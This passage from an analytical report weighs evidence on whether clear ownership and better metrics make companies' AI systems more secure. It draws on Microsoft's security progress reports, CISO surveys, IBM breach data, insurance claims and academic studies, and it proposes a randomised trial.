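In 2024 Microsoft also named 13 deputy CISOs in its product groups. According to GeekWire, they report to the office of the company's CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy, senior executives review security progress every week, and the board gets an update every quarter. Reporting to the CISO's office should help the deputies stay independent of the product managers they work with. Microsoft later linked ordinary employees' performance reviews to security standards too, CIO Dive reported.

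The deputies form a council that, according to Microsoft's annual report, approves the company's security risk assessment and decides how much cybersecurity risk is appropriate. At the retailer, the board sets the limit and the head of product accepts risks within it. Microsoft's arrangement gives security executives more power, but the people who set the level of risk don't gain from launching a product. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists new deputies for suppliers, for business functions such as marketing and finance, and for compliance with EU cybersecurity law.

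That report listed 28 objectives, with five nearly complete and 12 showing significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three at their target state, three nearly complete and 12 with significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the number with at least significant progress rose only from 17 to 18 in eight months, although some of those objectives advanced further.

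Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the announcement of the July report, gives more detailed results.

| Kind of measure | Results in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Login protection that resists phishing on 99.97% of user and device pairs; 83% of software build pipelines unable to use unapproved package sources |
| Activity | 1.4 million unused apps removed; more than 550,000 serious open-source vulnerabilities fixed; more than 100 new detection rules |
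| Performance | Engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings of an AI system that looks for weaknesses |

The coverage figures are high, and removing an unused app takes away something an attacker could use. But the announcement doesn't include the number of successful intrusions, how long Microsoft took to detect them, or an estimate of remaining losses. A board that received only these figures would know that the company had done a lot of work, but not how much risk remained.

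AI appears in the reports mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders. In November, 95% of employees had completed a course on AI-powered attacks. The AI system in the July results examines a cloud service's code, accounts, network and live settings together to find weaknesses that reviewing any one alone would miss. The 90% figure means that fewer than one in ten of its findings were false alarms, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses the system missed.

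The July summary describes a Microsoft product for securing AI agents themselves, which gives each agent its own managed identity with limited access. The summary gives no figure for how many of Microsoft's own agents have such an identity.

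## Do clear ownership and better metrics make AI systems more secure?

Clear ownership and better metrics probably make AI systems more secure, but nobody has shown it. CISOs who report clear ownership tend to be more confident, and research on ordinary data breaches suggests that some kinds of leadership and outside checking help. No published study appears to have compared the number of AI incidents at companies with and without an accountable owner, or with and without good metrics.

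### Surveys of confidence

The most direct evidence is *CISO Perspectives on AI Risk*, which IANS (2026) and Artico Search published in August, based on their spring survey of 113 CISOs. CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes. The survey also compared CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic.

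| What the CISO reported | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined ownership of AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| Owns the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |

Chance would rarely produce a 34-point gap in ownership unless one of the groups was very small. But the same person gave both answers in every comparison, so a CISO who is having a bad year may call the risk high, the programme immature and the ownership unclear. The gaps would then appear even if ownership had no effect on attacks. Clear ownership could also make a CISO more confident without making the company safer. At the online retailer, a CISO who has just seen the customer service agent fail its first attack test has good reason to be more pessimistic than one who has never tested it.

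The Cloud Security Alliance and Google made a stronger claim in the title of their announcement, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). They surveyed 300 IT and security professionals in the summer of 2025. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. They rated maturity by whether respondents said their organisation had comprehensive AI policies, partial guidelines or policies still in development.

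| What respondents reported | Comprehensive policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adoption of AI agents | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Had tested AI for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |

Neither row measures security. Adopting agents early may increase the risk, since it makes new attacks possible, such as tricking the retailer's agent into paying refunds. Companies that plan to use agents also have a reason to write policies first, so the plans may have led to the policies.

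### IBM's data on breaches

IBM's yearly study is at least based on real breaches. IBM sponsored and analysed the latest edition, and the Ponemon Institute did the research (IBM, 2026). Of the 602 organisations studied, 21% reported an AI breach, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, compared with 97% the year before (IBM, 2025).

The 92% means little unless we know how many of the other organisations lacked the same controls. For a rough comparison, IBM also reports that only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data.

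| | Organisations | Had an AI breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Did not report using them | 361 | 116 | 32% |

Access controls are a plausible reason for the eightfold difference, but the 92% and the 40% may come from differently worded questions. A company that has just had an AI breach is also likely to conclude that its controls weren't "proper". Every organisation in the study had a breach of some kind, so a company whose controls stopped every attack could not appear in the table.

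IBM's figures on governance are harder to interpret. ComplexDiscovery's analysis of the report, *Policy without control* (2026), notes that 68% of the organisations had no finished AI governance policy (35% had none and 33% were still developing one), up from 63% a year earlier. The share reporting an AI breach also rose, from 13%, but the two years' samples differ, so this doesn't show that missing policies caused the increase.

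It would help to know how many companies without a breach have a policy. In the IANS survey, 66% of CISOs said their organisation had a dedicated AI policy, about twice the 32% in IBM's study. The two surveys used different definitions and reached different kinds of company, so the gap doesn't show that policies prevent breaches.

Only 19% of organisations in IBM's study said their governance and security teams coordinated their work on AI. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) quotes IBM as saying that this lack of coordination could lead to blind spots and slower responses. That is a reasonable guess, but the figure doesn't show whether coordination affects either.

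The cost figures have similar limits. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Organisations with good identity and access management had breach costs about $226,000 lower, roughly 5% of the average. ComplexDiscovery notes that IBM looked at each such factor in isolation and didn't establish cause. IBM also sells identity and security products. None of these figures estimates the cost of having no accountable owner.

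### Insurance claims

Insurers have a financial reason to count losses carefully. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) analyses the claims of an insurer whose clients have average revenue of about $2 billion. In the first half of 2026, the insurer recorded no losses from prompt injection, misuse of agents or other attacks specific to AI. Social engineering, which means tricking people, accounted for 85% of losses.

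This seems to contradict IBM's finding that a fifth of breached organisations had an AI breach. Part of the explanation may be that insurers file some AI breaches under ordinary software flaws or supplier failures. They could do so with the 27% of AI breaches in IBM's study that came through compromised plug-ins, applications or connections between programs, and with another 27% that came through badly configured cloud services. Many AI incidents may also be too small to claim for, like the retailer's $900 in wrong refunds.

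Resilience attributes 5.4% of losses to governance, which it defines as gaps between policy and practice, such as misconfigured logins and failed payment controls. The share was 15.5% in the second half of 2024 and 1.7% in the first half of 2025. A few large claims can change the share that much, so it doesn't reliably show whether governance is improving.

The insurance broker Marsh compared thousands of organisations' answers about their own security with their insurance claims, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. For example, if 10% of the others had one, 8.7% of those that rehearsed would. This supports the retailer's drills for stopping its agent, although companies that rehearse probably take other precautions too.

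### Executives, boards and ordinary breaches

Academic studies have used data on real breaches to examine how security relates to who makes decisions, but mostly with data from before companies had AI agents. The study closest to the question of ownership, *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020), followed 504 US universities and colleges for four years and found fewer breaches where IT decisions were centralised. The difference was greater at universities with a more varied mix of systems. This gives some support to central rules on AI agents, but centralising IT decisions doesn't necessarily mean making one person responsible for security.

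Studies of executives also tend to find fewer breaches where leaders understand technology. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* examined breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found fewer at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise or whose top management team included a CIO. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018 and found that a chief executive's IT experience and a board's ties to technology companies reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger firms relative to smaller ones.

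There is less evidence about CISOs themselves. A 2010 Ponemon study, described in Prince's *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO* (2010), found that breaches in five countries cost 21% less per record when a CISO led the response. This finding is about the cost of a breach, not its likelihood. More recently, *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* (2025) examined how promoting CISOs to the top management team affected innovation, rather than security.

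The link between board committees and breaches depends on how the data are analysed. Frank's *Board technology expertise and data breaches* uses 70,606 yearly company records from 2004 to 2021, including 1,080 breaches. In a simple regression, most forms of board oversight were associated with more breaches. When Frank controlled for lasting differences between companies, those with cybersecurity committees had fewer breaches.

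The best evidence for outside checking is Liu's *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (2023). Auditors of public companies have to test some of the controls on information systems, and Liu found that better auditing made breaches less likely. The study used improvements in auditing that companies probably hadn't chosen in response to their own security problems. This supports having internal audit check the retailer's coverage and detection figures, though Liu studied financial audits, not security metrics.

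### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies often improve their security because they have been attacked. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 US organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018 the two groups had almost the same security products. By 2022 both had more, but the victims' products covered an average of 2.4 of five basic security functions, compared with 1.9 for the others. Someone with only the 2022 data could wrongly conclude that having more security products makes a ransomware attack more likely.

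Attacks can change governance in the same way. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes research that found companies with past breaches were more likely to give their audit committees a written role in IT governance. If the retailer appoints a head of AI security after losing money to a fraudster, a survey the next year will count it as having both a head of AI security and an AI incident.

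In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to remove this problem using data on 993 Israeli firms. In a simple regression, firms with all six basic precautions in the study, such as two-factor login and up-to-date software, were about ten percentage points more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year. They then used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether firms take precautions but should affect attacks only through those precautions. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented government security guidance issued in 2017, at least two years before the attacks.

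The result reversed, and for large firms with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, taking all six precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of five. Firms that follow guidance closely may also be more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, in which case the estimate would include the benefits of that general care. Still, this is better evidence than a simple comparison, and it supports installing basic controls, whoever owns them.

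Better detection also raises the number of known incidents. Suppose a company has ten AI incidents a year and detects two of them. It then appoints an accountable owner, who cuts incidents to five and improves monitoring so that the company detects four. The company is safer, but its number of known incidents has doubled.

This may have affected the research on executives. *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, by Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, is an earlier version of the study of executives' IT expertise. It used data from 2005 to 2013 and found that companies with IT-expert chief executives were more likely to detect and report breaches. The later version used data up to 2017 and found fewer reported breaches at such companies. Expertise may help a company both prevent breaches and notice them, and a count of reported breaches can't separate these two effects.

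Company size is a further problem, because large companies attract more attacks and are more likely to have specialised security staff. In the October IANS survey, 65% of the largest companies and 44% of the smallest had a head of AI security. The table applies those shares to 100 companies of each size and uses invented incident rates.

| | Had an incident, with a head of AI security | Had an incident, without one |
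|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 70% of 65 | 80% of 35 |
| Small companies | 10% of 44 | 20% of 56 |
| All companies | 46% of 109 | 43% of 91 |

Among both large and small companies, those with a head of AI security have a rate ten points lower than those without one. Their overall rate is higher, though, because they are more likely to be large, and large companies have higher rates. Researchers can adjust for size, but they can't easily adjust for every other difference, such as how many agents a company runs and what those agents can do.

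### What research on responsible AI found about ownership

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI at companies. The studies covered fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related work, so security was only a small part. Companies have created more specialised roles and formal procedures since 2019, but it is often unclear who owns tasks such as documentation. Review boards are rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development.

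The researchers recommend that companies make someone explicitly responsible for outcomes and provide dedicated staff and a way to escalate concerns. They also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adds roles, committees and documents without changing its decisions. A head of AI security with no time or authority would be an example. Metrics carry the same risk. Some companies included documentation in employees' performance targets, which kept people working on it, but practitioners in other studies worried that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

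These recommendations rest mainly on what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews and detailed accounts of single cases, such as the July incident at OpenAI, are good ways to learn how unclear ownership causes trouble, but they cannot show how many incidents a clear owner would prevent.

### A study that could answer the question

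An insurer could recruit 200 client companies that each run an AI agent able to spend money or change records, and randomly assign the companies to four groups of 50.

| | No new scorecard | A scorecard like the retailer's |
|---|---|---|
| No change in ownership | 50 companies | 50 companies |
| A named owner with authority to stop the agent | 50 companies | 50 companies |

Random assignment would make the groups similar on average in size, past attacks and everything else. It would also separate the effects of ownership and metrics, because the researchers could compare the 100 companies that got an owner with the 100 that didn't, and then do the same for the scorecard. All the companies should get equal attention from the researchers, since regular visits from a security expert might help by themselves. The researchers would also have to check that the new owners could really stop the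 agent.

After a year, outside testers who don't know which group a company is in would plant the same harmless attacks at every company. The main outcome would be whether the company blocked the attack or stopped the agent within an hour of its first wrong action. Because the testers would record the times, a company with better monitoring couldn't look worse by finding more incidents. If 40% of companies without a new owner passed and 60% of those with one did, a study of this size would detect the difference about four times in five, but it would detect a ten-point difference less than a third of the time.

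Insurance claims should be a secondary outcome. Insurers already match claims to questionnaires and outside scans of companies' systems, according to a presentation published by NAIC (2024), the association of US insurance regulators. But Resilience's figures imply only about 1.6 claims with a loss per 100 policies in six months, or about three among 200 companies, and none of its recent losses came from attacks specific to AI.

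If companies refuse to let chance decide who is in charge of their agents, the insurer could instead require each client to name an owner at its next renewal. Clients that renew in January would have an owner six months before those that renew in July, and the testers could attack both groups' agents in June. The two groups should otherwise be similar, because a company's renewal month depends mostly on when it first bought cover.
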